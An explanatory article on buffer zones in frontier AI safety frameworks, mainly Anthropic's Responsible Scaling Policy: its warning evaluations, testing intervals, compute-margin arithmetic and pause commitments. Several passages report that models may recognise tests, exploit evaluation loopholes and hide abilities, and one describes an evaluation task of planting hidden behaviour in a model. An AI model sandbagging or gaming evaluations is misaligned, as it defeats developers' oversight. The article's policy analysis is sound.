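# Buffer zones in AI safety frameworks: why developers halt before a capability threshold until the next safeguards are ready

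## Capability thresholds, safeguards and the gap between them

A frontier AI safety framework sets out how a developer of the most capable AI models will recognise that a model has become dangerous, and how the developer will respond. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. The frameworks require stronger protections for models with more dangerous abilities. A buffer zone is the margin a developer leaves between the point where it starts to act and the point where it thinks the danger begins. Developers want this margin because protections take time to build and nobody can measure a model's abilities exactly.

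The commitments in the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) cover only catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by a model and impossible without it.

### One example: help with a biological weapon

A person with an undergraduate science degree and some money who wanted to make a biological weapon would mostly lack expertise. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out that few people have this expertise, and even fewer also want to use it. A model that could act as an expert adviser, answering questions at every step and diagnosing problems from photographs of the work, would make that expertise available to anyone who could use the model.

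A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set one at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them. The Carnegie Endowment offers a more exact version, based on a hypothetical attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. A model is over the threshold if its advice gives that attacker a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

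Both wordings concern what the model can do, whether or not it would comply. A model that refuses every question about pathogens can still be over the threshold. Anthropic explained in 2023 that this is because someone with a copy of the model could almost certainly remove its refusal training for less than 1 percent of the original training cost.

Safeguards are the measures a developer takes in response. Against misuse, it can train the model to refuse, run classifiers (separate programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content), watch for suspicious accounts, and fix jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model break its rules. Against theft, it protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It needs both kinds of safeguard, because a thief with the weights can run the model without the classifiers. The security standard that Anthropic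 attached to its weapons threshold in 2025 covers criminal hackers, terrorist organisations and corporate spies, but not state programmes that specifically target the company. Even so, Anthropic expected to need roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees in or near security work to meet it. For other thresholds, such as the ability to automate AI research, developers also need safeguards against harmful action by the model itself.

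Under an if-then commitment, a developer whose model can do X must have safeguard Y in place or stop. In the Carnegie Endowment example, a developer may offer a model over the threshold only if a determined attacker would reliably fail to get weapons advice from it, and may keep the weights only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect such a model next year and people who never expect one can accept the same commitment. The sceptics foresee little burden beyond the testing.

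At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to monitor how close their models were to breaching them, and in extreme cases not to develop or deploy a model at all (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, archived by AGORA, 2024). They did not promise to keep any particular margin below those thresholds. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes if-then commitments as a key part of these frameworks, which differ in the size of their buffers, among other things. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve developers, found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

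### Levels of danger and levels of protection

A developer with more than one threshold can distinguish the levels by what a model can do. OpenAI does this with its "High" and "Critical" levels. As Bengio and colleagues summarise them, a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open unprecedented ones. Google DeepMind also defines its Critical Capability Levels by ability, and in the 2024 version of its framework the company left open which safeguards would apply at each level.

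The other way is to sort by the safeguards. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, are numbered tiers of safeguards, each meant for models of a given level of danger. In 2023 the company let the term do double duty. "ASL-3" meant mainly a set of safety measures, Anthropic explained in a footnote, but people could also speak loosely of "an ASL-3 model", meaning one with abilities that called for those measures and not yet for the next set. The original scheme looked like this:

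| Level | What the model can do | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously no risk of catastrophe, e.g. a program that only plays chess | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be of practical use | Protect weights from opportunistic thieves; train the model to refuse harmful requests; test for signs of ASL-3 |
| ASL-3 | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of acting and copying itself autonomously | Make theft unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive for states; pass expert attempts to extract dangerous help; test for signs of ASL-4 |
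| ASL-4 | Left open in 2023 | Left open in 2023 |

The double meaning caused trouble because a model can be dangerous in one respect and harmless in another. In October 2024 Anthropic restricted the term to safeguards and used separate capability thresholds to determine when each set of safeguards applied. Under the 2025 edition, for instance, a model able to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher needs ASL-3 protection against theft, but that ability alone does not require the ASL-3 measures against misuse by customers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the labels only for protections already in place for existing models, since the company had found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future ones.

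Anthropic based its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on biosafety levels, the US government's standards for handling dangerous biological materials. In both systems, higher levels require stricter precautions. But the highest biosafety level covers pathogens that scientists have studied, such as Ebola virus, so a laboratory can look up the right precautions before a sample arrives. The ASLs above the current one cover systems that nobody has built. Anthropic acknowledged this in 2023 and compared its position to "building the airplane while flying it". An AI developer has to guess which precautions a model will need, then train the model and test it to find out what it can do.

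### Why the threshold itself is too late

Developers need to stop before a capability threshold because tests are intermittent and inexact, and safeguards take time to put in place.

Developers test at intervals because they train models in discrete sizes and because a serious test may require further training to bring out what a model can do. A model can therefore be safely under the threshold at one test and well over it at the next. The tests are also indirect. Developers want to know whether novices with the model succeed in making and releasing a weapon more often than novices without it, but no one can run that experiment. The Carnegie Endowment describes the substitutes, which range from laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen to written questions about biology. Most tests in use in 2024 were the cheaper kinds, and they were deliberately easier than the real task.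 A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the threshold. The developer learns much less when a model passes, because the model may be near the threshold, over it, or merely good at written questions. Testers can also miss abilities that better prompting or tools would have brought out.

Safeguards also take time to develop. At the time of the Carnegie Endowment's writing, getting a model to refuse dangerous requests reliably, without refusing nearly everything, was still an open research problem, with no guarantee of a solution by any given date. Protection against theft requires new hardware, procedures and staff. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the higher levels might need technical breakthroughs as well as compliance work.

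Delays in testing and in building safeguards add up. Suppose a developer tests its model in January and July and needs eight months to build the next safeguards. The model crosses the threshold in March, and the July test detects this. Work on the safeguards starts then and finishes the following March, a year after the crossing. The developer could withhold the model from July onwards, but from March to July it would not have known that it needed to. If a test the previous July had triggered the work at a lower level of capability, the safeguards would have been ready when the model crossed the threshold.

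Some mistakes in that interval are permanent. A developer can switch off a model that it serves from its own computers, but it cannot repair copies made from published or stolen weights. Because weights can be stolen, the danger can begin before any release. Anthropic used the term "containment risks" for risks that come from merely possessing a powerful model, of which theft is the clearest example. Checking safeguards at launch is too late for these risks, because the protection has to be in place during training.

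A developer that acts before a model becomes dangerous will sometimes hold back a harmless one, while competitors with no such rule carry on. In 2023, Anthropic allowed for these false alarms by saying that if closer analysis showed a test had been too cautious, it would write a better test, amend its policy and resume training. This provision is sensible, but it leaves the developer to judge whether its own alarm was false.

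### Two forms of buffer

One form of safety buffer is the gap in capability between passing a warning evaluation and reaching the capability threshold. The warning evaluation is a test that a model is expected to pass before it reaches the threshold, and the developer treats a pass as the signal to act. In 2023, Anthropic aimed for a sixfold margin in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms), with a test at every fourfold increase.

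A developer can set a safety margin without giving it a number. By 2025 Anthropic had done this by shifting the burden of proof. The company had to make the case that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, and if it could not, it would act as though the model had crossed it. The margin had to leave some room for improvements in the months after testing, when customers might train the model further or thieves might steal it and improve it. Anthropic acknowledged that these effects are very hard to estimate.

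In the other form, the developer promises to write down the next level's tests and safeguards before it builds or releases models of the current level. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training its first ASL-3 model, ASL-5 before its first ASL-4 model, and so on. The company thought that if it specified every level at once, the specifications would soon be out of date. Staying one level ahead would give it standards for the next model without requiring it to guess at the one after that.

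A safety margin below the capability threshold and an advance definition of the next safeguard level guard against different failures. A developer with a wide margin but no definition gets an early warning, then has to decide which safeguards to require when it already has a finished model and is under commercial pressure. It may well set the standard at whatever it can already meet. A developer with an excellent definition but no margin knows exactly which safeguards it needs, but may discover that it needed them months earlier. Even a developer with both can lack the safeguards when it needs them, because they take longer to build than to define, and the margin may only leave enough time to define them.

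### What a developer can halt

"Pausing" can refer to at least four things, and a developer may do one without the others.

A developer can halt training so that the model does not become more capable. This is the most direct protection against theft, because capabilities that haven't been developed cannot be stolen. In 2025, Anthropic made further training depend on security. If it lacked the security required for a model, it would not train others that were equally or more capable. Once that security was in place, it could continue training even if the safeguards for customer use were unfinished.

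A developer can halt internal deployment, the use of a model by its own staff and systems. An unreleased model may already be writing the developer's code. An employee could misuse it, and a model with broad access could do damage on its own. In 2023 Anthropic extended its ASL-3 deployment measures to internal use. It also promised to log those models' internal outputs, keep the logs for at least 30 days and monitor them for attempts to act in the outside world.

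A developer can halt general release, meaning release to the public or all customers, while perhaps still giving a few vetted testers access. This addresses misuse by the public but doesn't protect the model from theft. OpenAI's first framework, as the Carnegie Endowment describes it, set different risk levels for halting release and development. If a model's risk remained "high" after safeguards, the company could not release it to users but could keep developing it. Only a "critical" rating stopped development as well. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found conditions for halting both development and deployment in all three of the early company policies. A headline that a company "will pause" under its framework therefore leaves unclear which activity stops and at what level of danger.

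The mildest measure is to halt sales to new customers while existing ones keep their access. In 2023, Anthropic reserved this measure for a released model that proved more capable than its tests had shown. The company would also check existing uses for serious risks. It did not expect to have to withdraw the model in most such cases, because the safety buffer meant that a model that belatedly passed the warning evaluation would probably still be short of the threshold.

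## Anthropic's 2023 policy: a compute buffer and a rule to define the next level first

Version 1.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, contained both forms of buffer. Anthropic judged that Claude 2, then its best model, needed only ASL-2 safeguards. It saw a real risk that the next generation would need ASL-3, and thought the ASL-3 requirements might constrain its work within a year or two. Anthropic therefore intended the buffer for use soon and gave it numerical values. It has since rewritten the policy several times, reaching version 3.4 in July 2026.

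### Setting the warning evaluations

A model was classed as ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of copying itself and running without human help. Abilities that appeared only after extra training or with better tools also counted if these additions cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

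The policy details a warning evaluation for the second ability, which Anthropic planned with advice from ARC Evals (now called METR). It consists of five sample tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. One is to write a simple program that spreads itself across badly secured machines, another is to plant hidden behaviour in a small open-source language model, and a third is to add a feature to web software. The model gets ten tries at each task, with about $1,000 of computing per try, and passes the task if it succeeds at least once. It passes the evaluation if it passes at least half of the tasks.

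This is a low bar, since with five tasks a model could reach it with three successes in fifty tries, as long as each success came on a different task. Anthropic counted one success in ten because it thought someone could probably improve such a model easily until it succeeded far more often. To avoid false reassurance, the company would also train the test model in general computer use and train it not to refuse, and a person would read the records of failed attempts to check for trivial causes, such as getting stuck in a loop.

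Anthropic described the 50 percent line as a conservative choice that put the safety buffer into practice. But it also used 50 percent on the same tasks to define the ASL-3 threshold for autonomy, so readers could see no gap between the two to serve as a buffer.

This caused an argument a year later. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical forum post with replies from Anthropic staff, records it. The critic had accused the company of taking a threshold from the policy and passing it off as a mere "yellow line" in its test report on the model Claude 3 Opus. An employee replied that staff used "yellow line" for the score above which they could no longer rule out the dangerous ability, and "red line" for the higher score at which the ability would definitely be present. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic had called the five tasks placeholders, so the threshold had to refer to tasks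 of that general kind and difficulty. This reading is fair, though several well-informed people needed some effort to reach it. The critic accepted it and withdrew the accusation.

Anthropic did not yet have a misuse test to publish. It planned to work with biosecurity experts in three steps: identify who might attempt which attacks, decide which model abilities would give them unacceptable help, and find measurable signs that a model had those abilities or would gain them with further scaling. To save effort, it might start with a simple multiple-choice test and run a thorough one only on models that did well. The company warned of disagreement at every step, including about how much risk existing models posed.

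### When the tests are run

Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months.

Effective compute accounts for better algorithms. If a developer finds a method that gets the same result from a quarter of the computation, a model trained with it has four times the effective compute of one trained with the old method on the same hardware for the same time. Anthropic intended to track effective compute through measures such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen before.

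The three-month tests cover improvements that this measure can miss. After training ends, people keep finding better prompts, building better tools and fine-tuning the model (training it a little further for particular tasks). These changes can make a model more dangerous without a large new training run.

A model tested in the middle of a training run has not yet been fine-tuned, so it may do badly on a test that the finished model would pass. Anthropic promised to fine-tune unfinished models for testing, and relied on the buffer to cover what this missed. Before each run, it would also forecast how likely the new model was to reach the next level. The forecasts were for executives and the board and did not bind the company to anything.

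### How much room the buffer leaves

Anthropic aimed to have its warning evaluations trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. This gap had to be larger than the fourfold increase in effective compute allowed between tests, because a model could cross the warning threshold just after one test and continue training until the next.

Take the effective compute at the warning line as 1, so that the danger begins at 6, and suppose that a test falls just before the line:

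| Effective compute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | Anthropic tests the model, which narrowly fails the warning evaluation. Training continues |
| 1 | The model could now pass, but no test is due |
| 3.96 | Anthropic tests again, four times further on. The model passes |
| 6 | The model reaches the capability threshold |

If the tests work, the remaining room in the worst case is 6 divided by 3.96, or about 1.5. In the best case, a test falls exactly on the line and the full factor of 6 remains. In general, the guaranteed room is the size of the buffer divided by the interval between tests.

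So the "sixfold" buffer guarantees a factor of 1.5. Part of that is reserved so that Anthropic could keep training during a test. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive put the growth in available computation at eightfold a year. If effective compute grew at that rate, it would increase by a factor of 1.5 in about ten weeks. Whether that is enough time depends on how long the safeguards take to build.

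The calculation also assumes that every test gives the right answer. If the test at 3.96 wrongly shows the model below the line, the next one on the compute schedule comes at 15.84, more than two and a half times the danger point. A three-month test might catch the error sooner, or it might repeat it.

Anthropic suggested testing at every doubling of effective compute, or widening the buffer, at higher levels, where mistakes would be worse. With tests at every doubling, a sixfold buffer would guarantee at least a threefold margin in effective compute.

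This reasoning assumes that the buffer is in fact sixfold. To set a test at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous, Anthropic would have to predict from a model's score what the same kind of model could do with six times the effective compute. In 2023 it offered no method for this and wrote only that it had "aimed" for six.

### What happens when a model passes

If a model passes the warning evaluation and Anthropic has already built the next level's containment measures (mainly protection of the weights against theft), the company activates them and continues training without pausing. The buffer is meant to make this possible.

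If the measures aren't ready, Anthropic pauses training and studies how dangerous the model is. If it finds that the alarm was false and the real margin is wider than sixfold, it can resume training under a new test and an amended policy. If it finds that the model is close to the next level, training stays paused until Anthropic has defined that level in writing and put its containment measures in place.

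In the worst case, Anthropic would find that the model had already crossed the threshold during training. It would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior staff, including the chief executive and the head of information security, would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic would then review the incident and change the policy to prevent a repeat, for example by testing more often.

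The pause covers both further training and release of the model that passed, and it has no time limit. Existing customers keep the models they already have. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to wait. Without that promise, the other commitments would have been worth much less, because a company that runs out of money during a pause has a strong reason to decide that its test was too cautious.

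Anthropic may resume training once it finishes the containment measures, but it may not release the model until world-class experts have tried and failed to extract seriously dangerous help from it with all its protections switched on. Anthropic expected this testing to take at least many dozens of hours for each subject. A model could therefore spend a long time cleared for further training but not for release.

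Anthropic was more lenient with models already on sale than with unreleased ones, which it would withhold from everyone if they passed the warning evaluation. If a model passed only after release, the company would halt new sales but let existing customers keep using it. If it found an emergency among those existing uses, it would add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving those customers responsibly.

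The buffer makes this defensible. Suppose the test at 0.99 was correct, the test at 3.96 gave the wrong answer, and Anthropic released the model as it stood. When the company discovers the mistake, the model is still below 6, so existing customers do not have a dangerous tool and the company has time to add safeguards. Anthropic therefore expected that it would not have to withdraw a model in most such cases. This reasoning holds if the error was smaller than the buffer. But the company would be relying on it just after learning that its tests had missed something, before it knew how large the error was.

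### The rule to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3

To continue past the ASL-3 warning line, Anthropic had to define ASL-4 as well as have the ASL-3 safeguards ready. This rule was meant to ensure that a company training an ASL-3 model would already have a test for when to pause again.

Anthropic stated the rule in several ways. The wording changes within the policy itself, and changes again in the announcement that Anthropic published alongside it and in the speech that Amodei gave six weeks later:

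| Where | What Anthropic would define | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, overview | "ASL-4" | "by the time we reach ASL-3" |
| Policy, list of commitments | "ASL-4 evaluations" | "before we first train ASL-3 models" |
| Policy, summary table | "Capabilities and warning sign evaluations" | "before training ASL-3 models" |
| Policy, ASL-3 measures | "a definition of ASL-4 capabilities along with warning sign evaluation protocols" | "Before we first train ASL-3 models" |
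| Announcement | "ASL-4 measures" | "before we reach ASL-3" |
| Amodei's speech | ASL-4, "rigorously defined" | "by the time ASL-3 is reached" |

The biggest difference is that the policy's detailed commitments required Anthropic to describe the dangerous abilities and write tests for early signs of them, while the announcement said it would define the safeguards themselves. If Anthropic had done the former but had no idea how to protect an ASL-4 model, it would have kept the promise in the policy and broken the one in the announcement. Most people presumably read only the announcement, so they would have expected more than the policy guaranteed.

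The deadlines differ too. In the policy, Anthropic explained that "before we first train ASL-3 models" meant before continuing to train a model once it passes the ASL-3 warning evaluation, which comes before the ASL-3 threshold. "Reaching ASL-3" could mean the same point or the threshold itself, which could come at up to six times as much effective compute. These differences mattered in 2025, when Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 and people disputed whether it had defined ASL-4 in time.

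Under every wording, Anthropic had to have the ASL-4 safeguards built only later, when a model passed the ASL-4 warning evaluation.

Defining every level in 2023 would have avoided the problem of deadlines, but Anthropic expected such definitions to become outdated quickly. The right tests and safeguards would depend on practical experience with ASL-2 and ASL-3 models, and Anthropic had little of that experience yet. ASL-4 tests looked especially hard to design because a model that capable might notice it was being tested and hide its abilities, and because nobody knew how to predict what a large group of such models could do together.

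The company published a rough guess about ASL-4 models so that it could begin preparing. Such a model might be the main source of danger in a field such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown indefinitely in the real world, or greatly help a malicious group trying to build its own AI. Anthropic thought that protecting it would require better security than the strongest technology companies had, good enough to make theft prohibitively costly even for states. This would probably take new research and several years of planning.

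Under that estimate, the rule could leave too little time for the security work. Anthropic thought its next generation of models might reach ASL-3, and it did not have to define ASL-4 until then. If the work then took several years, the company could avoid a long pause only if progress from ASL-3 to ASL-4 was slow or if it had begun preparing based on the guess.

### Did the policy require a pause?

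Anthropic wrote in bold type in the policy that following the scheme committed it to stop scaling, hold back new models, or both whenever it could scale faster than it could comply with the safety procedures. Scaling included better algorithms as well as larger training runs, so Anthropic could not get around the commitment by improving its algorithms instead of running larger training runs. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote more softly that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause" training when safeguards fall behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, called the commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

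It also argued that such a pause would encourage safety work. The pause ends when the safeguards are ready, so everyone who wants to train the next model has a reason to finish them. Staff can use the strongest permitted models to help. If all the leading developers adopted the same rule, they would compete to solve safety problems. Amodei reported that teams such as security and red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) had needed to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready for the first ASL-3 models.

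Some early readers doubted that these conditions would ever stop the company. The ASL-3 security requirements were expensive but mostly familiar, so Anthropic could meet them and carry on. Defenders replied that this was the intention, since a developer that prepares in time shouldn't need to pause. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy argued that campaigners for an AI pause lacked a coherent proposal. Anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and could ask developers to write it into policies like Anthropic's.

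A more damaging objection came from a commenter under *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a forum post that reproduced the announcement. Writing after the Seoul summit of 2024, the commenter argued that the policy did not strictly require pausing, because Anthropic could revise it and end any pause by lowering its requirements. The commenter also saw little reason to assume that the requirements would be strong enough, since those for ASL-4 did not exist and those for ASL-3 were vague, with no independent analysis of the remaining risk. The commenter predicted that Anthropic would not wait until it had adequate safeguards.

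The commenter was right about the policy's text. Amending the policy was one of the official ways to end a pause if Anthropic found that its test had been too cautious. Anthropic also wrote that it might substantially loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe.

Anthropic did make it harder to weaken its commitments quietly. Its board had to approve every change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside panel with no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic had to publish the change before acting on it. These rules have some value because they make a retreat visible, but they don't make one very difficult, since the board belongs to the same company that wants to resume training. The Trust could eventually have chosen most of the board, but the commenter noted that it had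 appointed only one member at a time when it was entitled to appoint three of the five.

The commenter considered three defences of Anthropic. The first was that most people do not expect AI to threaten humanity's existence soon, so they could reasonably treat a departure from safe practice as an unlikely case. The commenter replied that Anthropic itself thought such AI was reasonably likely to arrive soon. The second was that the commitments would hold if other companies made them too, so less careful competitors were to blame for any weakness. The commenter said this might well be true, but that Anthropic could then have told people its promise depended on its competitors. The third was that saying so would hurt Anthropic's business and help worse companies. The commenter thought this "pretty fair", but still wanted the company to correct misleading impressions, especially among its own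 employees. The commenter objected mainly to how Anthropic described its policy, and thought that if the company really was more responsible than its rivals, it would probably be better for it to continue than to stop.

In October 2024 Anthropic relaxed one of the two original conditions for ASL-3, within thirteen months of setting them. It turned the autonomy threshold into a "checkpoint". A model that reached it would prompt further testing and faster preparation of safeguards, but would no longer automatically require the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original threshold while it was still working out what the threats were, and now thought that those abilities did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. No model had reached the threshold, so the company did not make the change to avoid a pause.

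### The first year in practice

When it replaced version 1.0 in October 2024, Anthropic disclosed four ways in which it had fallen short of the policy:

- It finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks with others without updating the policy, which on one reading it should have done.
- Some of its tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers.
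- In one area of risk, it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

The company judged that all four posed minimal risk. This is easy to accept for the late tests, because staff had used the three days to improve them.

Weak elicitation is more serious, because a test that fails to bring out what a model can do uses up the buffer without anyone noticing. Anthropic wrote that the risk of "substantial under-elicitation" was low. In the discussion under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an Anthropic employee corrected this, writing that there had been significant under-elicitation but that the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to have taken them across. This defence is more convincing, but it would not work for a model near a threshold.

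Of the four shortfalls, the missing buffer matters most. Without tests designed for a known margin, nobody can tell whether a model that just passes them is at a sixth of the dangerous level or at nine tenths of it, and the calculation with fourfold test intervals has no basis. Anthropic explained that its techniques could not confidently predict the buffer, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered this safe for the time being, while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but conceded that it might need quantitative predictions in future. Anthropic mentioned the other three shortfalls in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, but reported this one only on its page of policy updates.

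*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* notes a further lapse that was not among the four. In 2023 Anthropic promised to publish a fuller list of the ASL-3 security measures it had implemented once the research organisation RAND released a report on protecting model weights. RAND released the report in May 2024, but Anthropic never published the list. In October Anthropic published a detailed description of its planned ASL-3 security controls, many of them already in place. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* welcomes the description, even though Anthropic called it non-binding.

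Anthropic responded to its first year under the policy mostly by loosening the rules it had found hard to follow. It moved the time-based tests from every three months to every six, because the shorter interval had led staff to put frequency ahead of quality. It still required full testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute. But it dropped the requirement for a sixfold buffer, calling a precise margin an "aspirational goal" that the science of testing could not yet support.

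## How wide a buffer has to be

When Anthropic dropped its sixfold requirement in October 2024, it set no new number and asked instead for "informal estimates" of how further training and research would change what its models could do. That left open whether six had been too small, too large or about right. The right width depends on how much ability the test failed to bring out, how much the model could improve after the test, how far off the forecasts could be, and how long staff need to build safeguards.

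### From width to time

A buffer in effective compute shrinks as the developer trains larger models and finds better algorithms. If effective compute grows by a factor of g every year, it grows by a factor of g^t in t years. A buffer of factor b runs out when g^t equals b. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the time it lasts, in years:

t = ln(b) / ln(g)

In a footnote to the July 2026 edition of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic uses hypothetical figures to explain what it would mean for progress to double in speed. It supposes that in a year developers use three times as much computation and their algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the speed, two years of progress would fit into one, and effective compute would grow by 9 × 9, or 81 times, in a year.

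| Buffer | Lasts at 9x a year | Lasts at 81x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (Anthropic's nominal buffer in 2023) | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| 1.5 (what remains in the worst case with tests at every fourfold increase) | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |

The times halve because ln(81) is exactly twice ln(9).

A developer can also run the calculation backwards. If its safeguards take T years to build and it wants to keep training in the meantime, it needs a buffer of g^T:

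| Time to build the safeguards | Buffer needed at 9x a year | Buffer needed at 81x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 | 3 |
| 8 months | 4.3 | 19 |
| 1 year | 9 | 81 |
| 2 years | 81 | 6,561 |

When progress doubles in speed, a given buffer lasts half as long, but the buffer needed for the same work is squared. These widths also don't account for the gap between tests. A developer that tests at every fourfold increase has to multiply them by four, so eight months of work at the slower rate requires a buffer of about 17-fold, nearly three times what Anthropic aimed for.

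When safeguards take years to prepare, the buffer becomes impractically wide. Even if security for ASL-4 models took only two years, rather than the several Anthropic expected, the warning evaluation would have to identify a model with little more than 1 percent of the dangerous model's effective compute. Anthropic could not confidently do this even for a model with one-sixth of that compute.

A developer that is willing to stop training needs a much narrower buffer. Once it stops, it loses money and market position while it builds safeguards, but training no longer brings its models closer to the threshold. The buffer then has to cover only capabilities gained between tests, capabilities that testers missed, and later improvements to the existing model. Anthropic's original design makes more sense if the developer is willing to pause, because two months is a reasonable time to finish a round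 of tests but far too short for a major security programme.

All these figures use effective compute as a rough stand-in for dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues describe current abilities as "jagged", because leading systems excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. A ninefold increase in effective compute might take a model most of the way to a threshold for cyberattacks but hardly any closer to one for biological weapons. Effective compute also grows unevenly, since one large new training run can use up months of buffer at once. The formula is useful for planning, but it can't give the exact time left before a model reaches a threshold.

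### Ability that testers fail to bring out

Suppose a test underestimates a model by a factor of two in effective compute, so the model passes the warning evaluation at 2 instead of 1. If the developer tests at every fourfold increase, the model could reach almost 8 before anyone notices, although the danger begins at 6. With this testing interval, any underestimate larger than a factor of 1.5 can exhaust a sixfold buffer.

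A result from September 2026 gives some idea of how much testers can miss. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores, published on the same day, for one OpenAI model on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. The scores differ because ARC Prize ran the model in two harnesses. A harness is the software that presents the task to a model and relays its moves. The model scored 62.7 percent, at a cost of $26,000, in the Standard harness, where it can carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 percent, at a cost of $19,000, in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work.

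The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7 percent in the adapter, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That was 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort in the Standard harness. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8 percent in the Standard harness. Switching from Sol to Astra therefore added 55 points there, and changing the harness added another 37. The comparison is loose because points near the top of a scale do not mean the same as points near the bottom, but a tester who knew only the Standard harness would have missed a gain of the same order as the difference between the two models.

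OpenAI had run into the problem two months earlier. Sol's low scores puzzled the company because the same model had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a small fix, which was to let the model retain its reasoning and condense its history. With both settings on, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

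These percentages come from puzzle games, not weapons tests, and nobody can convert them into a factor of effective compute without knowing how scores rise with scale. But the way OpenAI found the error should worry anyone who relies on dangerous-capability tests, because the company investigated only after a disappointing score. On a test for help with biological weapons, a low score is good news and allows the developer to release the model, so staff have to search just as hard for ability the test missed when they would prefer not to find any.

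A better harness will not help if the model behaves differently because it has recognised the test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A wider buffer helps little here, because it works by lowering the score at which the developer reacts, which assumes that a more capable model will score higher. If a model can keep its score low, the developer may get no warning however wide the buffer is.

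### Improvements after the test

A model's abilities can grow after its developer has finished training it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard estimate of how much. It reviews techniques such as giving a model a web browser, prompting it to reason step by step, and having it choose among several of its own answers. To compare them, it measures each technique's "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which training compute would have to increase to improve performance by the same amount without the technique.

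In one example, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a second copy, trained to judge solutions, picked the one it rated most likely to be right. This pair outperformed a model with 175 billion parameters that was trained on the same problems but answered without a judge. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the technique improved performance more than a 26-fold increase in training compute did. Training the judge took about 0.05 percent as much compute as the original training.

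| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Browsing the web to answer questions | More than 13 | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
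| Choosing among 100 answers with a trained judge | More than 26 on maths | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| An agent that searches through possible solutions and reflects on them | More than 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |

Most of the techniques reviewed were worth more than a factor of 5, and some more than 20. If these figures are accurate, one typical discovery could use up nearly all of a sixfold buffer, and a better one could exceed it by a factor of three.

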